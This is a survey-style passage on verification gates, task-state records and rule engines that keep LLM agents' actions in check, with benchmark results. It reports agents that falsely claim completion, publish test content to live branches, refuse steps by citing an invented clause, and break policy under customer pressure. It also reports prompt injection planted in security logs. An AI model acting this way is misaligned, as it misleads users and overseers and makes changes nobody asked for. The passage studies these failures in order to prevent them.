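The ALFWorld results are hard to compare because the baselines differ so much. Jiang and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-27B solved 80.7% of tasks in the plain loop and 88.1% with ACCORD. Oh and colleagues report that the same model solved 98.8% in the plain loop, 99.3% with ACCORD and 99.5% with BLACKSWAN. The 18-point difference between the baselines is more than twice the gain that Jiang and colleagues found from ACCORD. Oh and colleagues gave their agent two worked examples for each type of chore and a description of every command, including the rule that it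 can carry only one object at a time. Such details may explain much of the gap. A baseline of 98.8% also leaves almost no errors for a gate to catch, so the test provides little evidence about BLACKSWAN.

### Changes that the agent never proposes

If the agent forgets to disable the third alarm, a gate on writes can't catch the omission because there is no write to check. Oh and colleagues found that such omissions were the most common error for every system they tested. Per hundred of the harder tasks, agents missed 24.9 required changes with ACCORD and 16.1 with BLACKSWAN. A single task can contain several omissions. With BLACKSWAN, agents also made 39% fewer changes with wrong values and 26% fewer changes that the task did not call for.

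The check can catch some omissions while the agent is still working. If the agent proposes a write that disables the alarms for two of three cancelled meetings, asking whether it covers every cancelled meeting leads to the third alarm. This works when the missing change belongs to the same group as a proposed one. It is less likely to help when the agent has forgotten a separate part of the request.

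In AppWorld, an agent has to call a special function to declare a task complete. Both systems treat this call as a write and also check it. ACCORD's grounding agent uses the same prompt as for any other action. BLACKSWAN replaces its usual question and asks which part of the task the agent has not done yet.

BLACKSWAN checks for unfinished work by matching the words of the task to functions. When the agent first lists an app's functions, the model copies out each thing the task asks that app to do and names the function that does it. When the agent tries to finish, the harness shows the model a list of the matched write functions that the agent has never called. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund a broken kettle and cancel an order for a spare lid. If the agent issues the refund and then tries to finish, the cancellation function will still be on the list. The list is a very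 small task record kept outside the model, an idea that other systems develop much further.

The list does not show when the agent called the right function for only some of the items, so BLACKSWAN also prompts the model to go through the task word by word. A suspicion counts as confirmed only if the model can quote a supporting line of output or documentation. BLACKSWAN puts the question to the model at most twice per task.

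As expected, BLACKSWAN rejected this final call more often in tasks that eventually failed (20.7%) than in those that succeeded (2.9%). ACCORD rejected it in 1.8% of failures and 4.1% of successes. These percentages group tasks by how they ended, so they are not false acceptance rates. If BLACKSWAN correctly rejected a premature finish and the agent then completed the work, the task counts as a success. Still, in nearly four out of five failed tasks, BLACKSWAN did not reject the call.

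An omission at this stage is easier to repair than an incorrect write, because the agent can still disable an alarm it overlooked.

Coding agents have the same problem, since they often declare unfinished work complete. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking such agents, using seven models and tasks from two coding benchmarks. In eight of them, the agent had to recheck its own work when it tried to finish. In another four, a second, usually cheaper model examined the result, ran its own tests and reported any faults. Two of these also gave the second model a record of the agent's steps.

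| On the Terminal-Bench tasks | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The agent rechecks its own work | 0.7 to 6.0 points |
| A separate critic runs its own tests | 5.9 to 9.5 points |

The critics raised the total cost by 13% to 25%. Versions that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish and sent it back to work raised it by 60% to 76%, largely because the main model had to do much more work. On the second benchmark, the best self-check gained 6.2 points, almost as much as the best critic's 6.6, but again at a higher cost.

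In one task, an agent had to write a pattern that would find dates in a log. It tested the pattern on lines where the date came after the network address and declared the task complete. The critic tried a line with the date first, and the pattern missed the date. The critic had raised a case that the agent's own tests left out, much as BLACKSWAN did with the cancelled meetings. BLACKSWAN uses the agent's own model and most of its history, so raising such cases doesn't always require a separate critic.

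A final check can also do damage if it can write to the environment. When the harness told one agent to recheck a website deployment, the agent tested it by publishing dummy content to the live branches. It left the content there and failed a task it had passed without the recheck. ACCORD and BLACKSWAN prevent this by blocking every write during a check.

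## Keeping the task record outside the model

During a long project, a user may ask an agent for steps out of order, cancel some and mention finished ones again. The agent then has to track which steps are finished, which are waiting for other steps and which are cancelled. BLACKSWAN's list of functions the agent has never called covers a small part of this. A fuller record gives the status of every step, and a program outside the model can maintain it.

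Such a record can influence the agent to different degrees. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared four setups using the same projects and model. In the first, the agent worked from the transcript alone. In the second, it also saw an accurate checklist. In the third, it received an explicit instruction with each request. In the fourth, it received the instruction, and a gate blocked any action that contradicted the record.

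### The simulated projects

Each run simulates a procurement project. The brief lists the steps, such as obtaining an insurance certificate or placing the main equipment order, and gives each step's completion code and the steps that must come before it. The user then sends 44 messages. In a ten-step project, 16 of them concern a particular step, and each of these carries a new work order number. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line, which the researchers call a booking, containing the step's completion code and the current work order number.

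Midway through, the user cancels one step and changes the dependencies of some others. The user also asks for two steps before they are ready, twice mentions finished steps, asks about the cancelled step, and once explicitly orders a redo of finished work. The brief says that each step happens once unless the user explicitly orders a redo. A run succeeds only if the agent carries out exactly once each requested step that is ready, honours the redo, and books nothing else. Ordinary code scores the runs by matching the booking lines exactly.

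### Statuses and receipts

The instructions and the gate both depend on a state machine, here a small program that gives each step one of four statuses:

- *cancelled*, if the user has cancelled it
- *done*, if a receipt for it exists
- *blocked*, if a step it depends on is not yet done
- *to do*, in all other cases.

The agent's own model supplies the contents of the task record. One call extracts the steps and their dependencies from the brief, and another updates them when the user changes the plan. For each request, a third call, the matcher, picks the step the user means and judges whether the user has explicitly told the agent to redo it. Ordinary code then works out the statuses. A mistake in any of these calls goes straight into the record or the instruction. The checklist has no such mistakes, because the test program writes it from the true state.

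Running a step produces a *receipt*, a record that proves the step ran. Only a receipt can mark a step as done. If the agent's word were enough, a made-up claim to have a certificate would unlock every step that depends on that certificate. The work order number prevents the agent from passing off an old receipt as new work.

In this test the agent writes the booking line itself, and writing the line counts as doing the work. A real agent could write the line without doing the work, so Zhang and colleagues built a second version in which each step is a tool that writes the work order number to a file as a receipt. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a stronger form, in which the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call. The signature covers the tool's name, its input and output, and the number of results, so any later change invalidates it. A signed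 receipt proves that a step ran, but not that it was the right step.

*LedgerAgent* (2026) applies a similar rule to facts about the environment. Only successful read calls change its record, and a map that the developer writes for each domain determines where each result goes. The record is included in the agent's prompt, and ordinary code checks each write against it. Using a map avoids errors in compiling the record, but someone has to write the map in advance, whereas Zhang and colleagues build the record from whatever project the user describes.

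### A finished step booked twice

In one ten-step project, the user asks for the insurance certificate and the agent books it under work order W1941. Five messages later, the user asks the agent to sort out the delivery insurance. The user gives a new number, W7375, but doesn't ask the agent to redo anything. The agent should confirm that the certificate is done.

With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B books the step again. With the checklist, it writes that the step is "already marked DONE in the checklist" but still books it again. When it is told that the step is done and not to redo it, it replies that it completed the work under W1941 and books nothing. It also books nothing new in the run with the gate, so the gate has nothing to refuse.

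A new request with a new number looks like a new order, and a person might hesitate too. To check the wording, Zhang and colleagues had three separate sessions of Claude Fable 5 judge 94 such messages in light of the brief. By majority, the sessions classified 90 as mentions of finished work and none as new orders.

### Results with and without reasoning

The table shows the share of ten-step projects completed without a single error, over 128 runs per figure.

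| What the agent has | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38% | 25% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 32% | 80% |
| Instruction with each request | 84% | 68% | 88% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Qwen3-235B without reasoning handled 91% of individual messages correctly from the transcript alone, but one error in 16 messages is enough to spoil a project. The gate raised per-message accuracy to 99.9%.

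The 98% measures the accuracy of the record more than the quality of the agent. A program that books every request and remembers nothing would score 99% behind the same gate, because the gate blocks bookings the program should not make. The instruction tests the agent better because the agent can ignore it.

When the model reasons before each reply, the weaker arrangements improve and the gaps narrow. In ten-step projects, the transcript alone then does as well as the checklist, and the differences between neighbouring arrangements are no longer statistically significant. In 15-step projects with more dependencies, the scores with reasoning are 63% for the transcript alone, 88% for the checklist, 95% for the instruction and 93% for the gate.

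This improvement depends on a clear brief. In an earlier set of runs, the brief did not say that each step happens only once, and reasoning raised the transcript score only from 27% to 29%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed 16 of 32 projects with reasoning under that brief. It completed all 32 using only the transcript once the brief included the rule. A capable model with clear rules may therefore need no separate record for projects of this size.

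With reasoning enabled, most of the errors that remain with a gate are steps the agent fails to carry out. Across the Qwen3-235B runs with a gate, the agent refused 17 times to carry out a step that the instruction correctly told it to take. In nine of these cases, it cited a "project terminated" clause that did not exist. A gate can block an action based on a confabulation, but it cannot make the agent carry out a step it has refused because of one.

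The extra control here takes little compute, unlike BLACKSWAN's investigation before each write. The checklist used 34% more tokens than the transcript because every message repeated it. The instruction and the gate led to shorter replies, so they used no more tokens than the transcript, even with generous allowances for the matcher and for compiling the record.

### How much the scoring matters

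Some of the agent's errors are partly due to the format. The agent sometimes declined a request correctly but quoted the code and the work order number in its refusal, which the main scoring counts as a booking. When Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases, Qwen3-235B without reasoning scored 50% with the transcript, 79% with the checklist, 90% with the instruction and 98% with the gate. The checklist looks far more useful by this measure than by the main scoring, which gave it 55%.

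Tool calls avoid the ambiguity, because quoting a number in a refusal doesn't run anything. Over 50 ten-step projects with tools, Qwen3-235B scored 34%, 62%, 96% and 98% in the same order. The checklist cut repeated steps from 39 to 2, but the agent still ran 20 steps before those steps were ready. A checklist may therefore stop most double bookings by an agent that uses tools, but it may not be enough to make the agent do the steps in order.

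The scoring also affects how the checklist compares with records that the agent writes. Zhang and colleagues had the agent keep its own status list, which the harness displayed unverified in place of the checklist. The agent completed 70% of ten-step projects with its own list, compared with 55% with the accurate checklist. They suggest that the agent may follow a status more closely when it has written it than when it has only read it. Under the more lenient scoring, however, the figures are 81% and 79%, which leaves little difference to explain. When the agent did repeat a step, its own list nearly always showed the step as done.

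Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, lowered success from 84% to 39% without the gate and from 98% to 66% with it. The gate still blocked wrong bookings, but the agent more often failed to make the right ones.

### The gap between belief and action

Zhang and colleagues studied why agents repeat finished steps by returning to 248 moments in the transcript-only runs when the user mentioned a finished step. They asked Qwen3-235B to reply again with one thing changed, and did the same at 100 such moments in the version with tools.

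| Change | Booked again, text | Ran again, tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 9% |
| Checklist added | 10% | 2% |
| Instruction not to redo the step added | 1% | 0% |
| Agent's earlier booking reworded as prose | 36% | 8% |
| Agent's earlier booking deleted | 79% | 13% |

In most of the repeats without any change, the agent named the step, checked that its prerequisites were complete and booked it without considering whether it had already done the work. Its own earlier booking line was mainly what kept it from booking a step twice. Qwen3.6-35B failed differently in the text version, where it often stated that the step was done and that it would not book it again, then wrote the booking line anyway. It almost never did this with tools.

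Other researchers have found the same gap between the state a model can report and the action it takes. They often call the state information a *belief*, meaning only that they can obtain it from the model's answers or decode it from its internal activations. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They describe three moves in which the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common this is.

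*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones, while a background process kept switching the locks. The process announced which file had changed but not whether it was now locked. At 400 saved decisions, Qwen3-8B chose the next command under different conditions. The table shows how many times it tried to move or delete a file and how many of those attempts targeted a locked one.

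| Before the command | Attempts | On a locked file |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 43 | 21 |
| Accurate table of every lock | 101 | 32 |
| The model's own reasoning | 52 | 3 |

The table of locks made each attempt safer, but the model made more attempts, so the number of violations did not fall. Reasoning nearly eliminated violations. Filler of the same length did not help, so the content of the reasoning mattered, not just the extra computation.

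Mouseli and Moayedi think that reasoning both updates the state from recent events and connects the state to the commands that the task allows. A table does only the first. When they gave the model reasoning written for a history in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. It never did so with its own reasoning. The model's action seems to depend more on the conclusion of the reasoning than on the facts behind it.

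A checklist gives the agent a status and leaves it to work out what to do, while an instruction also supplies the conclusion. A model that reasons can often reach that conclusion from the checklist, which fits the results on task records. Similarly, Okcu and colleagues found that reasoning brought a model's actions closer to its belief without making the belief more precise. They estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given the model's decoded belief. The average loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the model's position had become harder to decode.

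Stating a belief in the prompt does not always improve the action, though. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play simple games repeatedly against an opponent with a fixed strategy. They trained a linear classifier to decode the opponent's strategy from the model's activations. The best reply to the decoded strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Adding the decoded beliefs to the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not reliably raise their earnings. The classifier learned from the true strategies, so it may extract information that the model cannot use.

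An explicit instruction has the opposite weakness, since a model may follow it even when the instruction is wrong. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, gave two models a short field that determined the correct action, then replaced it with a field from an unrelated case. GPT-5.4-mini followed the wrong field 96% of the time, and Qwen3-max did so 53% of the time. Checking that the field belonged to the current case reduced both rates to 3%. The field nearly stated the action, so the test shows how readily models copy a decision, much as they would copy an instruction from a faulty task record.

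### When the record is wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested this by corrupting the state machine at random. They marked unfinished steps as done, removed marks from finished ones, and deleted dependencies. Success behind the gate fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 corruptions per project, to 41% with about two, and to 6% with 6.5. A false "done" mark did the most damage, and the run failed in all 12 projects where it was the only corruption. A single deleted dependency did no harm in any of 16 projects.

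The gate caused only a small part of the damage. More often, the record wrongly showed a step as done and the agent obeyed the instruction not to repeat it, so the step was never carried out. The corruption did not affect the log of receipts, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that rebuilding the "done" marks from that log would have corrected 409 of the 417 affected decisions. Receipts cannot restore deleted dependencies, which come from the brief.

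Mistakes also arise without deliberate corruption. Across 1,280 projects, the compiled record wrongly blocked a step 35 times. In some cases a completion code was missing, in others a step still depended on a step the user had cancelled, and in a few the dependencies formed a loop. Ordinary code can detect all three problems without knowing the correct plan. Zhang and colleagues suggest turning off the gate for projects that fail this check and relying on instructions alone.

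### When the request matches the wrong step

In the main experiment, the user's requests came from a fixed set of phrases, and the matcher almost always picked the right step. Zhang and colleagues then had another model reword the requests in 64 projects. The matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to about 97.6%. Success fell from 100% to 78% with the gate, and from 92% to 58% with the instruction alone. Success with the transcript and the checklist, which don't use the matcher, did not change significantly.

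Each project had 19 requests that counted towards the matcher's accuracy. At 97.6% accuracy per request, only 63% of projects would have no mismatch if errors were independent. Nearly all the mismatches came from one expression, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher took for a different equipment step. The agent then received an instruction that the step was done or blocked, and left out the work the user wanted. When the agent read the same words in the transcript, it understood them correctly, so the matcher introduced an error that the agent alone would not have made.

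If a request could mean either of two ready steps, the matcher returned nothing and the agent received no instruction. The agent should have asked the user, but in 32 of 111 such cases it booked one of the steps. The gate allowed these bookings because it checks only whether a step is permitted, not whether the user asked for it.

This also caused errors with tools. When the user asked for a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes ran the missing prerequisites itself and then the step. Every call was permitted when the agent made it. A stricter gate that refused any step except the one the matcher had identified raised success from 88% to 96%, but it also makes the agent more dependent on the matcher.

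### When the decision depends on free text

*PM-Bench*, a test of whether agents remember to act at the right time, shows how harmful this dependence can be. The agent goes through a simulated week with 81 tasks, each due at a certain time or after a certain event. Some events appear in the story, but the agent sees the clock and other information only when it asks for them. A record can list the tasks, but a model has to judge from the text whether one is due.

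The table shows the average of four runs through the same week. The score is an F1, so both missed tasks and wrong selections lower it.

| What the agent has | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| List it writes itself | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Record displayed | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Instruction when a task seems due | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate that enforces the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
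| Gate that refuses only finished or cancelled tasks | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Displaying the record worked best or tied for best. With Qwen3.6-35B, the matcher recognised only 37% of the due tasks. The gate that enforced the matcher's judgement blocked about 22 selections per run, including 17 correct ones, and the agent did worse than with the transcript alone. The gate that checked only the recorded status did less harm, but it had little to block because the test already hides finished tasks from the menu.

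All the runs used the same week, so the exact figures may not carry over to other scenarios. The reason for the loss is more general. A receipt can establish that a task is finished, but "due" was only a model's interpretation, and the gate enforced it as if it had been verified.

### Airline bookings

Zhang and colleagues also applied the gate to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, an established benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. For these tasks, the gate checks each write against the booking database and 16 rules that a model extracted from the airline's policy, which does not require a record of task steps. One rule is that a customer can cancel only if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled a flight, or they have a business-class ticket or insurance. In every version, the agent's prompt included the whole policy.

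Qwen3-235B attempted 50 tasks twice under each version.

| Version | Runs passed | Runs with a wrong write | Rule-breaking writes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Relevant state and rules displayed | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

The gate raised the pass rate by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 26. Displaying the relevant state and rules without refusing anything achieved most of that gain, bringing the pass rate to 52%. The three versions with a check are too close to rank by pass rate. The gate's clearer advantage is that no rule-breaking write went through. When the agent could override the warning, it sometimes gave in to the customer. In one run it cancelled an ineligible booking "as a goodwill gesture" because the customer said a colleague had promised it.

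The gate barely helped Qwen3.6-35B, which went from 73.0% to 75.5%. Only 7 of its 200 runs without a gate contained a write that broke a rule, compared with 24 of 100 for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3.6-35B's wrong writes were mostly allowed actions with wrong details, such as the wrong flight or payment method. A developer can therefore estimate the benefit in advance by replaying past runs through the rules and counting how many contain a violation.

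The result also depends on how well the model extracts the rules. The rules used in the experiment would have blocked none of the 49 writes in the benchmark's reference solutions. A set that the model extracted from the same policy, using an earlier version of the rule format, would have blocked 10.

### Refusals that the user doesn't see

A gate can stop a wrong action and still leave the user with a false impression. In the procurement projects, the agent sent its reply and its booking in the same message. If the gate refused the booking, the agent learned this only when the user's next message arrived, after the user had read the reply. For 70 of Qwen3.6-35B's 86 refused bookings, the reply read as if the work had been completed. The record was right, but the user had no reason to doubt, for example, that the agent had placed an order that was still waiting for approval.

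False claims of completion have many other causes, but this one comes from the timing of the refusal and was easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues had the gate report the refusal within the same turn, before the agent wrote its visible reply. None of the next 89 refused bookings read as completed work. For Qwen3-235B, the number that did fell from 9 of 27 to 0 of 17. The share of successful projects did not change significantly.

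## Checking actions against written rules with ordinary code

The airline gate on τ²-bench checked each change to a booking against a set of written rules. Several other systems rely mainly on this design. The model outputs a proposed action in a fixed structure, such as a tool name with typed arguments, and a program accepts or rejects it. The program always returns the same result for the same action and records, regardless of any justification the model generates.

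Nguyen's *VerAct* applies the design to agents that could cause irreversible harm by exceeding a medication limit, breaching a financial threshold or skipping a required step. A language model proposes actions, and a separate layer of explicit rules checks them. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, VerAct succeeded 80.1% of the time and never broke a constraint. Guardrails made of generated code succeeded only 15.4% of the time.

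### A dose checked against a daily limit

Suppose a hospital lets an agent schedule a painkiller, and no patient may receive more than 4,000 mg in any 24 hours. The agent proposes a patient, a dose and a time. For a dose d at time t, the program accepts the proposal only if

d + (total given to this patient in the 24 hours before t) ≤ 4,000 mg.

To apply this rule, the program has to log each patient's doses. It should log a dose only when it has a receipt for it, because otherwise a dose the program refused would still count towards the limit.

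Patient A received 1,000 mg at 22:30 last night and the same amount at 06:00, 11:00 and 16:00 today.

| Proposed dose | Total the program finds | Verdict | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg for A at 20:00 | 5,000 mg | reject | over the limit |
| 1,000 mg for A at 22:45 | 4,000 mg | accept | within the limit |
| 1,000 mg for B at 20:00 | 1,000 mg | accept | the doctor prescribed it for C |
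| 1,000 mg for A at 22:45, after a dose at 18:00 that nobody recorded | 4,000 mg | accept | over the limit |

A language model checking the first proposal might count only today's doses, get 4,000 mg and approve. Nguyen found that having language models verify the actions lowered performance by 41%, and named two causes, temporal confusion (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). Forgetting last night's dose would presumably count as temporal confusion. A faulty check can also block good actions, so an agent can do worse with the check than without it.

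*From Scores to Steps* (2025) found similar weaknesses in medical calculations. When the researchers graded the choice of formula, the extraction of values and the arithmetic separately, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, because the earlier grading had missed some errors. Looking up formulas and running the calculation as Python code improved the results of several models. Current models are much better at arithmetic than GPT-4o. However, code only does the arithmetic, so a model that chooses the numbers can still choose the wrong ones.

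### Permitted actions and correct actions

The program accepts the dose for patient B because the rule covers only the amount, even though the doctor prescribed the drug for someone else. The hospital could add a rule that every dose must match a prescription, and the program would then reject this one. It would still accept a dose that the doctor had prescribed to the wrong patient. Each new rule can exclude some wrong actions, but an action can follow every rule and still be wrong.

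A count of zero violations is weak evidence that an agent did its job. If the same rules decide what the gate blocks and what counts as a violation, the count will be zero as long as the gate works as written. VerAct's success rate is more informative, since the agent failed in about one episode in five without breaking any constraint.

The gap is wider in the results of *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026). Its rules refer to the whole record of tool calls so far. One requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling a reservation, that none of its flights has departed. Another requires the amount of a refund to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. A similar rule for order numbers would have stopped the agent from refunding an invented order for the kettle.

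Soteria also has the model write a plan, which an automated verifier checks against the rules before any tool runs. A monitor then checks each tool call. The system broke no rules with any of the four models on any of the three benchmarks. The table shows how often it completed the task.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 35.1% | 11.6% |
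| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 56.1% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent obeyed every retail rule but failed nearly two thirds of the retail tasks. The plans probably explain much of Opus's high score on the retail tasks. Without any guardrail, it completed 53.5% of these tasks, and 46.5% without breaking a rule.

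On the airline tasks, adding the monitor to the rest of the system raised the share of Gemini's runs without a violation from 58% to 100%, but the share of tasks completed stayed at 62%. *SAGE* (2026) reports a similar result for a gate on agents that plan household tasks. The gate made more of the plans valid but no more of them correct, as scored by an independent benchmark.

Rules can also prevent an agent from finishing a task. On the file and document tasks, Opus completed 30.2% without guardrails and 18.6% with Soteria. However, it broke a rule in well over half of the tasks it completed without guardrails.

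### Trying again until the checks pass

When a check rejects an action, the agent has to find another. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks its rules while the model is still generating a tool call. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and samples one that complies. Other systems wait for a complete result and, if they reject it, return the reason.

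Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, proposes such a loop for coding agents, called the Dual-State architecture. A *guard function* takes a generated result and its context, and returns either a pass or a fail with feedback, such as the error from a failed test. The workflow moves to the next step only after a pass. After a fail, the failed attempt and the feedback go into the next prompt. The two states are the workflow's position, which depends only on the guards, and the store of everything the model has generated.

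If each attempt passes with a probability of at least ε, the chance that R attempts in a row all fail is at most

(1 − ε)ᴿ.

With ε = 0.5, ten attempts per step are enough to finish a ten-step workflow 99% of the time. However, the formula gives only the chance of passing the guard. If the model is usually wrong, many accepted results can still be wrong, as with the incident planner's gate, and more attempts do not lower the share that are wrong.

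Thompson tested 13 small models on three programming tasks, with up to three retries. Much of the improvement could have come from retrying alone. For example, Yi-Coder 9B passed one task 56% of the time on a single attempt and 98% of the time with the guard. At the single-attempt rate, four independent attempts would include at least one success 96% of the time. The feedback clearly helped StarCoder2 15B, which never passed a password-checking task in 50 single attempts but passed it 66% of the time with the guard.

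The loop worked much less well when the model also wrote the tests. In that experiment, the best model completed the password task in only 14% of runs. Its tests often expected the wrong error messages, so correct code could fail them. Similar faulty checks may also help explain why guardrails made of generated code did so badly against VerAct.

Zhang (2026), in *Harness as an Asset*, extends the loop to engineering designs that have to meet several constraints at once. The system, CAAF, tests each draft with ordinary code that reports which constraint the draft broke. A reviewing model turns this report into a suggested change. Parts that pass become read-only, so that fixing one fault does not bring back another. The loop ends when the draft meets every constraint or CAAF reports that the constraints conflict.

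In one test, a self-driving car travelling at 120 km/h enters heavy rain, which cuts its sensor range to 30 metres. The model has to choose a speed for the car to reach within five seconds. The car must slow to 55 km/h or less to be able to stop within 30 metres, but it must brake no harder than 2 m/s² to avoid being hit from behind. Within that braking limit, it would still be travelling at 84 km/h or more after five seconds, so no speed meets both conditions.

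GPT-4o never reported the conflict in 30 runs, while CAAF reported it in all 30 using the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A plain loop that returned the errors without locking anything never settled in 20 runs, mostly swinging between 55 and 84 km/h. Zhang also tried having two models debate and having a second model check the first, both on this problem and on a chemical reactor problem. Neither method found the conflict in any of 80 trials.

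GPT-4o did much better when the prompt mentioned that the requirements might conflict, and found the conflict in 90% of runs. CAAF's verdict also depends partly on a model. The code shows that a particular speed fails, but the reviewing model concludes that every speed would. In a version of the problem with a solution, CAAF found a valid speed in all 20 runs, but always on the first attempt, so the test doesn't show whether the reviewing model would give up too early on a harder problem. For many kinds of constraint, a mathematical solver could determine whether a solution exists, and Zhang notes that CAAF could use one.

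CAAF can retry freely because a draft design changes nothing. An agent would have to complete the whole loop before its first write.

### Who writes the rules

The main objection to this design is that someone has to write correct and complete rules. Zhang acknowledges that CAAF will converge on a flawed constraint as reliably as on a sound one. In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington warns that a missing rule leaves a gap in the protection.

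For Soteria, a model drafted the rules from the policy documents, and people checked them clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 rules. When He and colleagues audited the results, they still found wrongly encoded and missing rules, which they corrected. But a company using the system on live accounts might discover such a mistake only after it had caused harm.

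Amazon sells a guardrail, ARc, that divides the work in a similar way. According to *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a model combined with symbolic reasoning translates a written policy into logic, which experts can then refine. The translation happens once, in advance, so the effort is spread over many later checks, but the experts still have to notice what the policy left out.

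A system can also learn rules from its agent's failures. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. The agent has to select the thermometer before the object it wants to measure, and the wrong order can end the game immediately. MetaAct gives a model the logs of failed and successful runs and has it fill in a form. The model chooses one of six kinds of rule, such as "A must come before B", and supplies the details and a message for the agent. A fixed program turns the form into a guard, so the model never writes code.

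MetaAct then replays the logged runs to test the guard. It accepts the guard only if the guard

- blocks at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs
- blocks no more than 15% of the actions that had an effect in runs that succeeded or scored well enough
- blocks no more than 10% of the actions in successful runs.

The replay needs no new model calls, because code can check an old action directly. Including successful runs matters, because when the researchers at first supplied only failures from WebShop, the simulated online store, the resulting guard wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful runs.

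With the guards, the share of runs that broke a rule fell from 70% to 0% in ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% in WebShop. Average scores rose by 10.1 and 8.0 points out of 100, respectively. Writing the same rules into the prompt left the violation rates at 70% and 39%. When the guard rejected an action and returned the exact rule, the agent complied within two retries in only 35% of ScienceWorld cases but 88% of WebShop cases.

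Zhao and colleagues used the learned guards to count these violations, so the near-zero figures mainly show that the guards worked as written. The higher scores are better evidence that the rules were useful. But the agent still completed only 36.7% of the ScienceWorld tasks, and MetaAct found acceptable rules for just 10 of the 30 task types. Across several sets of proposed rules, 71% of the rejected ones had blocked nothing in the failed runs, even though the model could often describe what had gone wrong.

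Learning from failures requires examples of them. Failures are harmless in a game, but a hospital would have to take its examples from simulations or past incidents. A hospital also could not accept a guard that blocked one in ten of the doses in successful treatments.

### Where the inputs come from

A correct rule can give the wrong verdict if the model makes up the inputs. If the hospital agent supplied the patient's 24-hour total, it could invent a total of 2,000 mg and get a fifth dose approved. The program should instead read the total from the system of record, the database that the hospital treats as authoritative.

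Addington takes this approach in Agent-Lock, a gate for agents in security operations centres, where teams watch an organisation's network for attacks. The agent must state each action in a fixed form that includes its type, its target, the evidence for it and a way to undo it. A rule engine then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person. The engine uses the organisation's own inventory to determine how critical the target is, so the agent cannot get permission by describing a vital server as unimportant. It treats unlisted machines as critical and blocks any attempt to shut down or isolate a machine in the most critical group, such as a server that handles logins.

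The engine also checks sequences of actions. If the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute, a person has to decide, because steps that are harmless on their own can do damage together.

Addington tested the rules for individual actions on 50 synthetic incidents, with five runs each. Fifteen of the incidents were traps, in which an attacker had planted instructions in a log or faked evidence against an internal machine.

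| | No guardrail | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action against a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong action on a harmless anomaly | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong action in a trap | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock also checks how trustworthy the source of the evidence is. This check reduced the number of planted instructions that succeeded from eight out of ten to none. Eight out of ten is hard to reconcile with the table, in which only 22% of the traps worked on an agent with no guardrail.

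The trust check in the sample code reads the source's name from the agent's proposal, so an agent that wrongly attributed its evidence to a trusted sensor would pass. A safer rule would read the source from the log entry that the proposal cites.

The system of record can be wrong too. Agent-Lock copies the inventory every hour and caches entries for up to another hour, so its information could be almost two hours old. A server that became critical during that time would have no protection. Querying the live system before each write, as ACCORD and BLACKSWAN do, avoids this delay. But a live query would still not show patient A's dose at 18:00, because nobody recorded it.

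Some inputs, including the choice of patient, have to come from the agent. The hospital can narrow that choice by having the agent submit only a prescription number and a time, and having the program read the patient, drug and dose from the prescription. The agent then could not give patient B a drug prescribed for patient C, but it could still pick the wrong prescription.

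## Errors added when verified data are summarised

A model usually writes the message that reports the data to the user, and it can introduce errors there even when the data are correct and have passed every check. A gate on tool calls will not catch these errors because the agent makes no further calls.

The economist Brad DeLong (2026) gives a small example in *The LLM-Generating Machine Underneath the Dining-Room Side-Table Hallucinates Again*. Every three hours, a script on DeLong's computer emails any new research briefs and prints one line with the result. A local copy of Google's Gemma 4 then turns that line into a chat message. On one run, the script printed "No new briefs to send," and the model wrote that a comprehensive brief was now complete and described its contents and bibliography. The brief existed, but the script had emailed it about three weeks earlier.

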